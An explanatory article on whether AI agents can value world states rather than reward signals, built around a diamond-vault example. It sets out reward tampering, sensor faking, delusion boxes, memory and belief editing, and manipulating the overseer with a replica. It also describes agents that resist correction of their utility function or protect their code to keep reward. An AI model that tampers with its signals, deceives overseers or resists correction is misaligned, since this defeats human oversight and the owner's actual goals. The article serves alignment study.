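# Can an agent value the world itself? Goals about the environment and the internal representations they depend on

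## What is the difference between wanting reward and wanting a state of the world?

An environmental goal is a goal about the state of the world, such as a patient recovering or a diamond staying in a vault. It differs from a goal about signals, such as getting a high score or a reassuring picture on a screen. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because designers usually care about the world, but the systems they build receive only signals from it. A system may become good at obtaining those signals without bringing about what its designers wanted.

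An agent is any system that takes in information and chooses actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the usual formal picture as a loop in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The environment state, written s, is the actual state of the world outside the agent's representations. An observation, written o, is what the agent's sensors deliver, such as the pixels from a camera. A reward signal is a number delivered to a learning system. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, high numbers strengthen the behaviour that led to them, and a system may also come to pursue the numbers themselves. A utility function, written u, assigns values to outcomes, and an agent that has one uses it to rank its plans.

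A capable agent also needs a world model, an internal representation of the environment that it uses to predict what its actions will do. Much of a world model consists of latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers and never observes directly. For example, a doctor can read a patient's temperature from a thermometer but has to infer the infection causing the fever. Here, an agent "wants" something if its choice between plans depends on that thing, whether or not the agent has feelings.

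### A diamond in a vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), begins with a widely used example in which a machine-learning system predicts what a collection of cameras will see in a vault that holds a diamond. A simpler version has one camera and an agent that has to keep the diamond in the vault overnight. The agent sees the vault only through the camera, and it has two plans. If it guards the vault, the diamond is still there in the morning with probability 0.8. If it instead spends the night tampering with the camera, by attaching a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the vault goes unguarded and the probability falls to 0.5, but the camera shows a diamond whatever happens in the vault.

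| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays | Chance that the camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph | 0.5 | 1 |

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions that show how two agents with identical beliefs can choose differently here. Their reinforcement learning agent picks the action a with the highest expected reward:

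V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over states s and rewards r.

Here B(s | a) is the probability that the agent assigns to ending up in state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability that it assigns to receiving reward r in that state. Their utility agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s), summed over states s.

Suppose the reward is 1 when the camera shows a diamond in the morning and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeking agent values guarding at 0.8 and the photograph at 1, so it covers the lens. Now suppose u is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise. The utility agent values guarding at 0.8 and the photograph at 0.5, so it stands guard. Both agents know that the diamond has a 50% chance of being in the vault if they use the photograph, but this affects only the utility agent's choice.

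The difference can go unnoticed for a long time. If the agent is clumsy and its photograph would deceive the camera only seven times in ten, the photograph is worth 0.7 to the reward-seeker, so it keeps guarding. It stops only once it can fake the picture more than 80 percent of the time. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example about chess. An agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will try to win as long as it is only moderately intelligent, but a sufficiently intelligent one will see that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward. Good conduct from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence about which goal it has. A coding system that earns reward when its tests pass faces the same choice, since it can either write working code or alter the tests.

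Wireheading means obtaining a high measured value by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what it measures. The idea goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains, reported by Olds and Milner (1954) in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), describes a rat that kept returning to the corner of a box where it had received a mild current. After 24 hours without food, it entered a T-shaped runway with mash at both ends, stopped halfway down one arm, where the current came on, and never went to the food. The first rat given its own lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, credits the word "wireheading"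 to a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven. The rats are an imperfect example of wireheading in the modern sense, because experimenters had installed the shortcut and the rats learned by trial that it was rewarding, whereas the worry about AI also covers agents that work out a shortcut in advance.

### Where the chain can break

A chain of causes connects the diamond to the agent's next action. Light from the diamond reaches the camera, which sends pixels to the agent. The agent uses them to update its world model, including the latent variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. It then evaluates its available plans and acts on the best one, which changes what happens in the vault. Every link in this chain is a physical thing in the same world as the diamond. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent "embedded". It is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings,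 so its actions can affect its own machinery as well as the vault.

The evaluation is vulnerable wherever it depends on a number from outside. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a reward button when the agent does something they like. A capable reward-seeker will take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want. The programmers could seal the button inside the agent, in a box that punishes any attempt to modify it, but an agent that understood its situation would still have a motive to take over the box. In Everitt and Hutter's model, a judge who sees the state s issues an inner reward equal to u(s), but the agent receives d(u(s)). The function d leaves the reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state and replaces it in a corrupted one. Because d is part of the state s, whether someone has altered the channel is a fact about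 the world that the agent's actions can change.

A sensor can mislead even when it works correctly. ARC describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the camera works perfectly but the picture is misleading. Adding more instruments makes deception harder but does not rule it out. In a toy version that ARC proposes for experiments, two cameras watch the diamond and a pressure plate reports its weight. Faking the readings then requires putting diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. The limiting case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

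A misleading picture need not produce a false belief. An agent that put the photograph over the lens has good reason to leave its estimate for the diamond at 0.5, however bright the image. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page that quotes ARC's earlier report on the subject, applies this point to predictive models, which may contain the information that someone has tampered with a camera even when nothing on camera reveals it. An agent with accurate sensors can also have false beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole. They also sketch an agent in which the part that pursues goals becomes strong enough to fool the part that forms beliefs, though they call this a straw design and concede that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic.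 Herd and colleagues call the general case "representation hacking", in which an agent changes its own representations so that its goals appear fulfilled.

Even if an agent has working sensors and accurate beliefs, something in its model has to count as "the diamond", and that concept may have the wrong boundaries. If it covers any clear, faceted stone, a piece of cut glass will satisfy the goal, even when the agent knows it is glass. ARC considers a harder case, in which a robber leaves a replica that matches the original down to the position of each atom. Perfect knowledge of the atoms does not settle whether the owner still has her diamond. ARC's answer depends on why the image of the diamond stays the same. Normally it does so because a stable arrangement of atoms was left undisturbed, but here the arrangement was hugely disturbed in a way engineered to leave no trace. An agent whose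 concept of a diamond does not include its history would count the replica as the diamond.

### What the designer wants and what the agent can compute

The designer wants u(s) to be high, but the agent cannot compute u(s) because it has no access to the state s. It has a representation of the state, ŝ, built from past observations and its initial assumptions. Any value it assigns is a function of ŝ. In the formula for the utility agent, the agent sums over states as its world model describes them.

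Everitt and Hutter's utility function takes "(internal representations of)" the environment state as its input, and they count this among the main drawbacks of utility agents. A designer has to write the utility function u by hand, which is already hard for a vague aim such as making humans happy, and has to write it in terms of the agent's own representation. If that representation is a neural network, the designer may not know which pattern of activity stands for the diamond. With reward, she only has to signal how satisfied she is, which is a large part of why reinforcement learning is attractive despite the agent's incentive to take control of the signal.

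Everitt and Hutter argue that the utility agent does not wirehead, because the reward signal does not appear in the quantity that the agent maximises. This seems right about reward, but leaving reward out of that quantity does not protect the agent against errors in ŝ. Suppose the agent's model wrongly predicts that the photograph will scare off thieves, and so gives the diamond a 0.9 chance of staying safe under that plan. The agent will then cover the lens even though it is not maximising reward, and the true chance will still be 0.5.

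An agent can rely on a representation of the world without wanting that representation to be pleasing. A traveller who plans a route on a map wants to reach the town, not the mark on the paper. The utility agent used its model in the same way when it turned the photograph down. It judged the plan by what it predicted would happen in the vault and gave no weight to the picture it would later see. But an agent with an inaccurate model can still bring about the wrong outcome, just as a traveller with a bad map ends up in the wrong place.

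### Three ways to lose the diamond

If the owner arrives in the morning to find a photograph over the lens and the vault empty, at least three sequences of events could explain what went wrong.

The agent may have covered the lens deliberately because it wanted the reward that came with the picture. In that case, the odds in its model were correct and its concept of a diamond was sound.

Alternatively, the agent's concepts may have drifted. Herd and colleagues distinguish deliberate "hacking" from unplanned changes, which can affect motivations, as when a person learns to like mushrooms, or representations, as when someone decides that cows count as pets and starts to protect them accordingly. Their AI example is an agent built to maximise diamonds, whose designers define a diamond by the way carbon atoms attach to one another. As the agent learns about quarks and deeper physics, it may come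 to apply that definition to something else. Fixing the goal in code does not prevent this, because the representations the code takes as input keep changing. A night guard whose idea of a diamond had slowly widened to include pictures of diamonds could cover the lens with one in good faith.

In the remaining history nothing changed, because the agent's concept never referred to the diamond. ARC assumes a set of training examples in which the camera shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is in the vault, so success in training cannot show which of the two an agent has learned to care about. Herd and colleagues leave this case out of their categories because their subject is how goals change, and they refer to other work for the difficulty of specifying a goal correctly at the start.

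The histories call for different remedies. Removing the incentive to seize a reward would have stopped the deliberate cheat, but it would not have changed an agent that had learned to care whether the camera shows a diamond. That agent assigns the same values as the reward-seeker, 0.8 to guarding and 1 to the photograph, although its calculation doesn't include reward.

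## Why does judging plans by present values remove some incentives to cheat?

An agent can use its evaluation machinery to score plans in two ways. It can predict what score the machinery will produce after the plan has run, or it can apply its current machinery to the future it predicts. The two methods rank plans identically unless one of the plans interferes with the machinery.

In a third plan for the vault example, the agent spends the night breaking into the computer that stores its reward and setting the reward register, a small piece of memory, to 1. Like the photograph plan, this leaves the vault unguarded, so the diamond has a 0.5 chance of staying. The camera still works, so it also has a 0.5 chance of showing a diamond. If the agent has a stored utility function instead of a register, the equivalent plan is to rewrite that function to return 1 for everything.

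Three agents with the same beliefs score these plans differently. A reward maximiser scores each plan by the reward it expects to receive, an observation-utility agent by the picture it expects from the camera, and a model-based agent by the state of the vault that its world model predicts.

| Plan | Reward maximiser | Observation-utility agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
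| Seize the register or rewrite the utility function | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Using the evaluation instead of predicting it

The reward maximiser will seize the register, because 1 is more than 0.8. A stronger lock would make the plan less likely to succeed, but Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. They therefore look for designs that remove the motive. Punishing tampering has a similar weakness. Demski argues in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that the designers cannot list in advance everything they would need to punish, and that the agent keeps getting smarter while the reward circuit stays the same.

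The observation-utility agent, which Daniel Dewey described in 2011, has no motive to rewrite its evaluation. It ranks an action a by

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summed over observation histories o.

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to receiving observations o after taking action a, and u is its utility function when it chooses. When the agent considers rewriting u, it can foresee that its later self would give an empty shelf the maximum score. But it scores the plan with its present u, and the camera has an even chance of showing an empty shelf. The plan therefore scores 0.5, and the agent stands guard instead.

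### Which agents rewrite their own goals?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves when this protection holds. In one version of its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step, so the agent can give itself any goal at any time. Real systems have less freedom, so a proof that the modelled agent won't change its goal is reassuring about them too.

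They compare three value functions, which are rules for scoring a whole future. Each discounts the future, so utility one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

- The hedonistic value function scores each future step with the utility function that the agent will have by then.
- The ignorant value function uses the present utility function but predicts the agent's future actions as if self-modification had no effect on them.
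- The realistic value function uses the present utility function and correctly predicts that a modified agent will act differently.

Suppose the owner puts a new diamond in the vault every evening, the odds are the same each night, and γ is 0.9. A utility of 1 every night is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 in total, so guarding every night is worth 8. Suppose the agent considers guarding tonight while changing its utility function to one that always returns 1. The change takes no time, and from tomorrow the agent stops guarding because its new utility function gives it no reason to guard.

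| Value function | Keep the utility function | Change it to always return 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 5.3 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new function will rate every night as perfect. The ignorant agent sees no difference, since it expects to keep guarding either way. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for tonight and 0.5 for each later night, which comes to 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, so it keeps its current function.

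Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern holds more generally. For any hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent may or may not modify itself, and it can seriously damage itself by accident because its calculation does not penalise such damage. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself into versions that also choose optimally by its original utility function. The proof is by induction. If a new version would choose worse after even one possible observation, switching to it has a lower realistic value than staying the same, so the agent does not switch.

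The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a modified version might behave badly in circumstances that never arise. More importantly for the vault, it covers changes to the utility function but not to its input. In the paper's running example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it type in a new utility function for itself. A realistic agent will not use the bug, because its later self would be worse at winning. But the theorem leaves open whether the agent would alter the chessboard program to report a win.

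The protection also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the original utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses to rewrite the function itself. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may modify itself to stop exploring, or to stop learning about values if learning would change its utility function.

Everitt and Hutter later named the method "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. They suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The method needs query access, the ability to calculate the reward for a state without visiting it. Their toy example is a grid where an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock, but can flip these values by standing on certain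 tiles. With one diamond and three rocks, a standard reward maximiser flips the value of rocks and brings in everything, for a reward of 4 per step. A current-RF agent leaves the tiles alone, because under its present reward function the same pile is worth 1 − 3 = −2, while the diamond alone is worth 1.

The designers still have to decide whether the agent should plan for changes to its reward function. An agent that does so behaves like the realistic agent and protects its function, even from people who want to fix it. An agent that plans as if its function will never change has no incentive to block a correction, but it can make the correction useless. Everitt and Hutter imagine such an agent with the option to start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may understand that its user only wants a million diamonds and will later try to change its reward function, but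 it starts the process anyway because its present function rewards diamonds without limit. By the time the user intervenes, neither the user nor the agent can stop the process.

### The delusion box

An observation-utility agent will still cover the lens with a photograph, because its present utility function takes the camera's picture as input and the photograph guarantees a good picture. Demski gives the example of a system that learns to recognise successful bridge-building from what it observes, and then plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its designers can add training examples that show a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they cannot anticipate every such trick.

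Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make the problem general with their delusion box. They divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a box that sits between it and the agent. At each step t the inner environment produces an observation oᵉₜ, the box applies a function dₜ to it, and the agent receives

oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ).

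The agent's action also has two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩, where dₜ is the program for the box and aᵉₜ acts on the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The photograph over the lens corresponds to a function d that returns a picture of a diamond whatever it receives.

The paper considers four agents that differ mainly in their utility functions. All four are idealised learners that start with a prior probability for every computable environment and rule out those that contradict their experience.

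| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its latest observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Trying the box is worth at least p. Not trying it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes the agent would get full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.8, that threshold is about 0.83, and exploration can raise p above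 it.

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. The box can produce the shortest series of observations that meets the goal, while honest work usually takes longer. If the faked series takes 3 steps and the honest route takes 10, the agent will use the box when p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The agent deceives itself even though it applies a fixed utility function to the futures it predicts, as an observation-utility agent should, and has no plan to change that function.

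The prediction-seeking agent has the box produce something monotonous, since the real environment would keep surprising it. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box because it wrote the box's program and so learns nothing about the inner environment from its output. It can only rule out more possibilities by observing the inner environment itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving full proofs only in places.

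The deceptions also differ in how much information the agent loses. The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite the part of its observation that contains the reward, so it can still see the world clearly. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

An agent that can still see its environment can remain active after it has secured its reward. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The optimal reward-seeking agent then gets full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact. It therefore behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, and someone who wanted to switch it off would threaten its reward.

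Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Such an agent solves the problem of self-deception, but it would be a poor guard for the vault because it learns very little from a diamond that sits undisturbed on a shelf and might learn more from watching a burglary. The owner needs an agent that cares about both the inner environment and a particular thing in it.

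### Scoring the modelled state

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, weighing how well each model fits the history against how probable the model was to begin with. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over z.

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including its latent variables, and u_q gives the utility of that history. In the vault example, z might include whether the diamond is on the shelf.

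The history has to include the agent's own actions, because otherwise a night of perfect pictures would look the same whether they came from an untampered camera or a photograph. Including the actions lets the model discount the photograph and keep its estimate for the diamond at 0.5, so the plan scores 0.5.

One of Hibbard's two examples works like a game of guessing coin tosses. A machine in a closed room tosses a coin on every fourth step and otherwise leaves it alone. A screen outside shows which side is up, but the agent can override it to show anything. At each step the agent guesses which side will be up at the next step, and a correct guess has a utility of 1.

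During training, the agent learns that if it overrides the screen for a step or two between tosses and then stops, the screen returns to the side it showed before. Something other than the screen must be storing that information, so the agent adds a separate variable for the coin to its model. Its utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent matches this description to the coin.

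An agent that watches the screen without overriding it can be certain about three steps in every four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the override on, it loses track of the coin and averages 0.5, so it leaves the screen alone. If the utility function had compared the agent's guesses with the screen instead of the coin, the agent could have made the screen match every guess and scored a perfect 1.

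In Hibbard's other example, the utility depends on a variable that no sensor shows, and the agent again refuses to delude itself. He explains both cases by saying that the agent gets more utility when it can estimate the relevant variable more accurately, which requires it to keep observing. This explanation depends on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observation. It would then have no reason to protect its observations, but it would also gain nothing from the delusion.

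The same is true of the photograph. A model-based agent turns it down because covering the lens takes a night it could have spent on guard. If the agent could put up the photograph in a second and then guard the vault just as well, both plans would score 0.8 and the agent would be indifferent between them. The owner might prefer the plan without the photograph, since she also relies on the camera. A model-based utility function removes the benefit of a false picture, but it does not make the agent honest unless honesty is part of the state the agent values.

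Hibbard's approach also requires the designer to know enough about the environment to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests a utility function that returns 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, which only works if the agent's model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. The description might match nothing, or several things. The agent also has to find a good model, and since no known algorithm finds the best one, a real system would have to use approximations. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He does prove, for agents in general, that they will not rewrite their utility functions if they only modify themselves for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later removed that restriction for realistic agents.

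The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013) accepts this condition in a short follow-up note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but does not see it as a special weakness of his design. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, a mistake that does not involve wireheading. This reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, which harm any agent that plans. It is less reassuring if the agent's own actions can make its model inaccurate in a way that favours those actions.

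### When the evaluation depends on a person

Demski calls the reward maximiser's incentive to seize its reward system the "easy problem of wireheading". Observation-utility agents solve it by making evaluation part of planning. The "hard problem" appears when the designer cannot write down what she wants and the evaluation has to depend on what a human likes.

Suppose the vault's owner wants the agent to protect the diamond without injuring a burglar, waking the neighbours or welding the door shut, and she can't list everything else that would upset her. So she gives the agent a utility function that returns 1 if she is satisfied when she inspects the vault in the morning. Guarding the vault would satisfy her with probability 0.8. But the agent could also leave a convincing replica on the shelf in case a thief takes the original, and that would satisfy her with probability 0.95.

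The agent will prefer the replica, and the earlier fixes do not help. It scores the plan with its present utility function, its model is accurate, and it knows that the stone on the shelf may be a fake. The owner's satisfaction is a real state of the world, and the agent does bring it about. Her judgement was supposed to track the diamond, but the agent can influence her judgement directly. Everitt and Hutter describe a related problem called feedback tampering, in which an agent manipulates the user who trains its reward function or prevents the user from giving feedback.

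Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what the owner wants. Dewey proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions and weights each according to the evidence. This gives the agent a reason to learn about her wishes, but it does not settle what should count as evidence. If the agent treats whatever she says as proof of what she wants, it can talk her into saying that she only cares about a quiet night, and then satisfy her easily. A better design would disregard statements that the agent itself induced, but the designer would have to give it a way to tell persuasion from information.

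Approval-directed agents avoid the problem much as the observation-utility agent does. They choose each action according to how much the owner would approve of it now, rather than planning to bring about her approval in the future. Demski describes this as putting humans in the loop, just as the observation-utility agent puts the reward function there. If the agent asks her this evening whether it should make a replica to fool her, she will say no. The replica would leave her satisfied tomorrow, but the agent isn't maximising tomorrow's satisfaction.

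The approach has two main problems. First, the owner cannot rate every action herself, so the agent has to learn a model of her judgements, and she needs some reason to trust that model. It might predict her approval correctly for everything she has seen before and still be wrong about an unfamiliar action. Second, she may approve of something harmful because she does not understand what it will lead to.

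The other drawback is that this approach limits planning ahead, which is very useful. A chess player who looks many moves ahead may sacrifice a queen to win the game, but a supervisor who rates one move at a time might reject the sacrifice as a blunder. An approval-directed agent can make such a move only if the supervisor sees its point or trusts the agent's explanation. Demski notes that Paul Christiano has proposed ways to address both problems. Unless this one is solved, people who want results would have a reason to choose an agent that plans for itself, even though such an agent has an incentive to manipulate them.

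## How can an agent that values the world still corrupt its own picture of it?

A model-based agent rejects the photograph because its world model still gives the diamond a 0.5 chance of surviving the night, whatever the camera shows. But the agent's actions can also change its world model. The agent could overwrite a belief in its memory, erase its record of an action, or arrange to see only one kind of evidence. Such changes are representation hacking when they make an unfulfilled goal appear fulfilled.

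Herd and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies. Real bunnies need an environment that keeps them alive, so the agent might decide that simulating bunnies is a better use of its time. Its picture of the world becomes false if it comes to believe the simulated bunnies are real. If it knows they are simulations but still counts them as bunnies, its picture is accurate but its concept of a bunny is too broad.

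### Four kinds of goal change

Herd and colleagues classify goal changes by whether the agent's motivations or its representations change, and by whether the agent makes the change on purpose.

| What changes | Unplanned | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations | Motivation drift | Motivation hacking |
| Representations | Representation drift | Representation hacking |

Motivation drift can happen because value spreads by association. Things that reliably predict a reward tend to become rewarding themselves, which is how people learn that money is worth pursuing. Herd and colleagues point out that people also pursue redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. Researchers who study language models use the broader term "goal drift". *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from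 its original objective over time. This definition concerns behaviour, so it covers changes in both motivations and representations.

Representation drift changes what a goal applies to, even if the goal stays the same. An agent that tries to make people happy may use conventional methods at first and seem benevolent. As it learns more, it may conclude that forcing heroin on people achieves the goal better. This can happen without anyone rewriting the goal and without the agent trying to cheat.

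Motivation hacking is the deliberate rewriting that realistic agents refuse. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that keeps its owner in ecstasy, pausing only long enough for her to look after herself. She will refuse it if she judges it by its effect on her present goals, because she would stop pursuing them, but she will accept it if she judges it by her total future reward.

An agent that judges plans by its present goals has no motive for motivation hacking, at least in principle. It may still have a motive for representation hacking, because it can keep its goal and change the beliefs that the goal takes as input. Whether it has that motive depends on how it scores a plan that will change its beliefs.

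### Two rules for scoring a plan

An agent that wants the diamond to be in the vault can score a plan by how confident it will be in the morning that the diamond is there (the future-belief rule). It can instead score the plan by the probability its present model assigns to the diamond being there in the morning (the present-model rule).

Write D for the diamond being in the vault in the morning, and h for everything the agent will have to go on by then, including what it has seen and what it remembers doing. The future-belief rule scores an action a by

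V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · b(h), summed over h.

Here P is the agent's present model, and b(h) is the probability that the agent will assign to D once it has h. The present-model rule scores the same action by

V(a) = P(D | a).

The rules agree if the agent updates its beliefs correctly and remembers what it did. In that case b(h) equals P(D | h, a), the probability that its present model would assign to D after learning h. The future-belief score then becomes

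Σ P(h | a) · P(D | h, a) = P(D | a).

This is the law of total expectation. Each term on the left is the probability that the agent ends up with h and the diamond is there. Together they cover every case in which the diamond is there, so they add up to the probability of D.

An honest agent cannot expect to become more confident just by looking. Suppose the agent guards the vault and believes with probability 0.8 that the diamond is there, but its camera is right only 90% of the time. It will see a diamond with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which raises its belief to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. Otherwise it will see an empty shelf, which lowers its belief to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each observation, is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, the same as before the agent looked.

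With a perfect camera, the guard has a 0.8 chance of ending up certain that the diamond is there and a 0.2 chance of ending up certain that it is gone, so guarding scores 0.8 under both rules. The photograph scores 0.5 under both, because an agent that remembers placing the photograph learns nothing from it.

The scores diverge if the agent covers the lens and then forgets doing so, or if it spends the night breaking into its own memory to set the stored belief to 1.

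| Plan | Future-belief rule | Present-model rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the lens and remember it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cover the lens and forget it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set the stored belief to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that follows the future-belief rule will deceive itself, even though it knows while planning that the diamond has only an even chance of being safe. An agent that follows the present-model rule has no reason to deceive itself, because neither forgetting nor editing protects the diamond.

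Forgetting scores 1 only if the agent trusts the camera in the morning. If it finds a clear picture and a gap in its memory, it may suspect what happened. Suppose it thinks it was equally likely to have guarded the vault or covered the lens. The chance that there is a clear picture and the diamond is still there is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance of a clear picture at all is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Its belief that the diamond is there will be 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, which is worse than the 0.8 it could expect from guarding. Forgetting beats guarding only if the agent will later put the chance that it tampered below about 35%. Editing the belief directly avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on evidence.

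### What the present-model rule requires

The present-model rule works only if the present model represents the tampering correctly. To reject the edit, the agent has to understand that its belief is a number stored in memory and that changing that number will not affect the diamond. It might not learn this from ordinary experience. If its beliefs have always been accurate, the diamond has been safe every time the agent believed it was safe. A model that treats this correlation as causal will predict that setting the belief to 1 makes the diamond safe, so the edit will score 1 under the present-model rule too.

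The goal also needs a concept that excludes counterfeits, since accurate beliefs do not help if the agent counts a picture of a diamond as a diamond. Herd and colleagues therefore want designers to define goals so carefully that simulations cannot fulfil them. They suggest that this may be a relatively minor addition, given how hard it already is to define any worthwhile goal, but the comparison is not very reassuring because nobody has solved that larger problem.

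Finally, the agent has to apply the rule to every step that affects its beliefs, even steps that do not look like attempts to change them, such as choosing where to point the camera, which reports to read, what data to learn from and what to think about next. Herd and colleagues warn that an agent could change its representations through such choices until its goals seem fulfilled when they are not.

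Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the diamond is there, and has three sensors that are each right 70% of the time. One sensor reports that the diamond is there, and the other two report that it is gone. Together, the reports should lower the agent's belief to 0.3. If the agent reads only the favourable report and treats it as the only one, its belief will rise to 0.7 instead.

The present-model rule gives the agent no reason to skip the other reports, because skipping them does not make the diamond any safer and reading them might lead the agent to look for it. But the rule helps only if the agent uses it when deciding what to read. Once the agent has skipped the reports, its present model contains the mistaken 0.7. It can then apply the rule perfectly to every later plan and still fail to search for a stolen diamond.

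### Fast evaluation and habits of thought

Applying the rule to every choice would take a lot of computation. In model-based evaluation, an agent predicts what will happen and then scores the predicted outcome. In model-free evaluation, it skips the prediction and relies on how often similar situations have led to reward, which takes far less computation. Herd and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use model-based reasoning for only some decisions, and that they use quick model-free estimates to discard unpromising options when a choice is complicated.

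An AI system might have much more computing power than a person, but it would still have to choose which lines of thought to follow. If it had to predict a whole future before each thought, it would be at a severe disadvantage against a system that used quick estimates.

Quick estimates can favour a plan that a full calculation would reject. Herd and colleagues suggest that this may be why people are not immune to wireheading. Someone who has never used a pleasure implant has still enjoyed new pleasures, so the idea of a new and easy source of pleasure already appeals to her. Similarly, an agent might learn to seek favourable reports if they have usually come before reward.

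Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses its thoughts by quick estimates but evaluates its actions with a full model. This should stop it from editing its memory, provided that editing counts as an action. It would do less to prevent selective attention, since the agent would still choose what to think about by habit. The harm from this depends on whether the agent finds out about its mistakes. A guard that ignores bad news will lose diamonds, but learning should weaken the habit if the guard reliably learns of the losses. It will have no reason to change if it hears of losses only through the reports it has got used to ignoring.

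### Tampering with the input

In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna consider how to stop an agent from faking the input to its reward function. They describe an observation as O = O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ describes how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. Some variation in Θ is harmless, as when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it changes Θ beyond the range that the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver, use it to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

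A camera shows whatever is in front of it, even if that is a photograph of the diamond. The picture then no longer depends on the diamond itself, which is why the definition refers to features that matter for the task. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" only for direct tampering with the reward signal and treats input tampering as a separate problem, which can arise whenever the reward function cannot observe the whole state.

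In Everitt and Hutter's grid example, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Each time it steps on a particular tile, it adds a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

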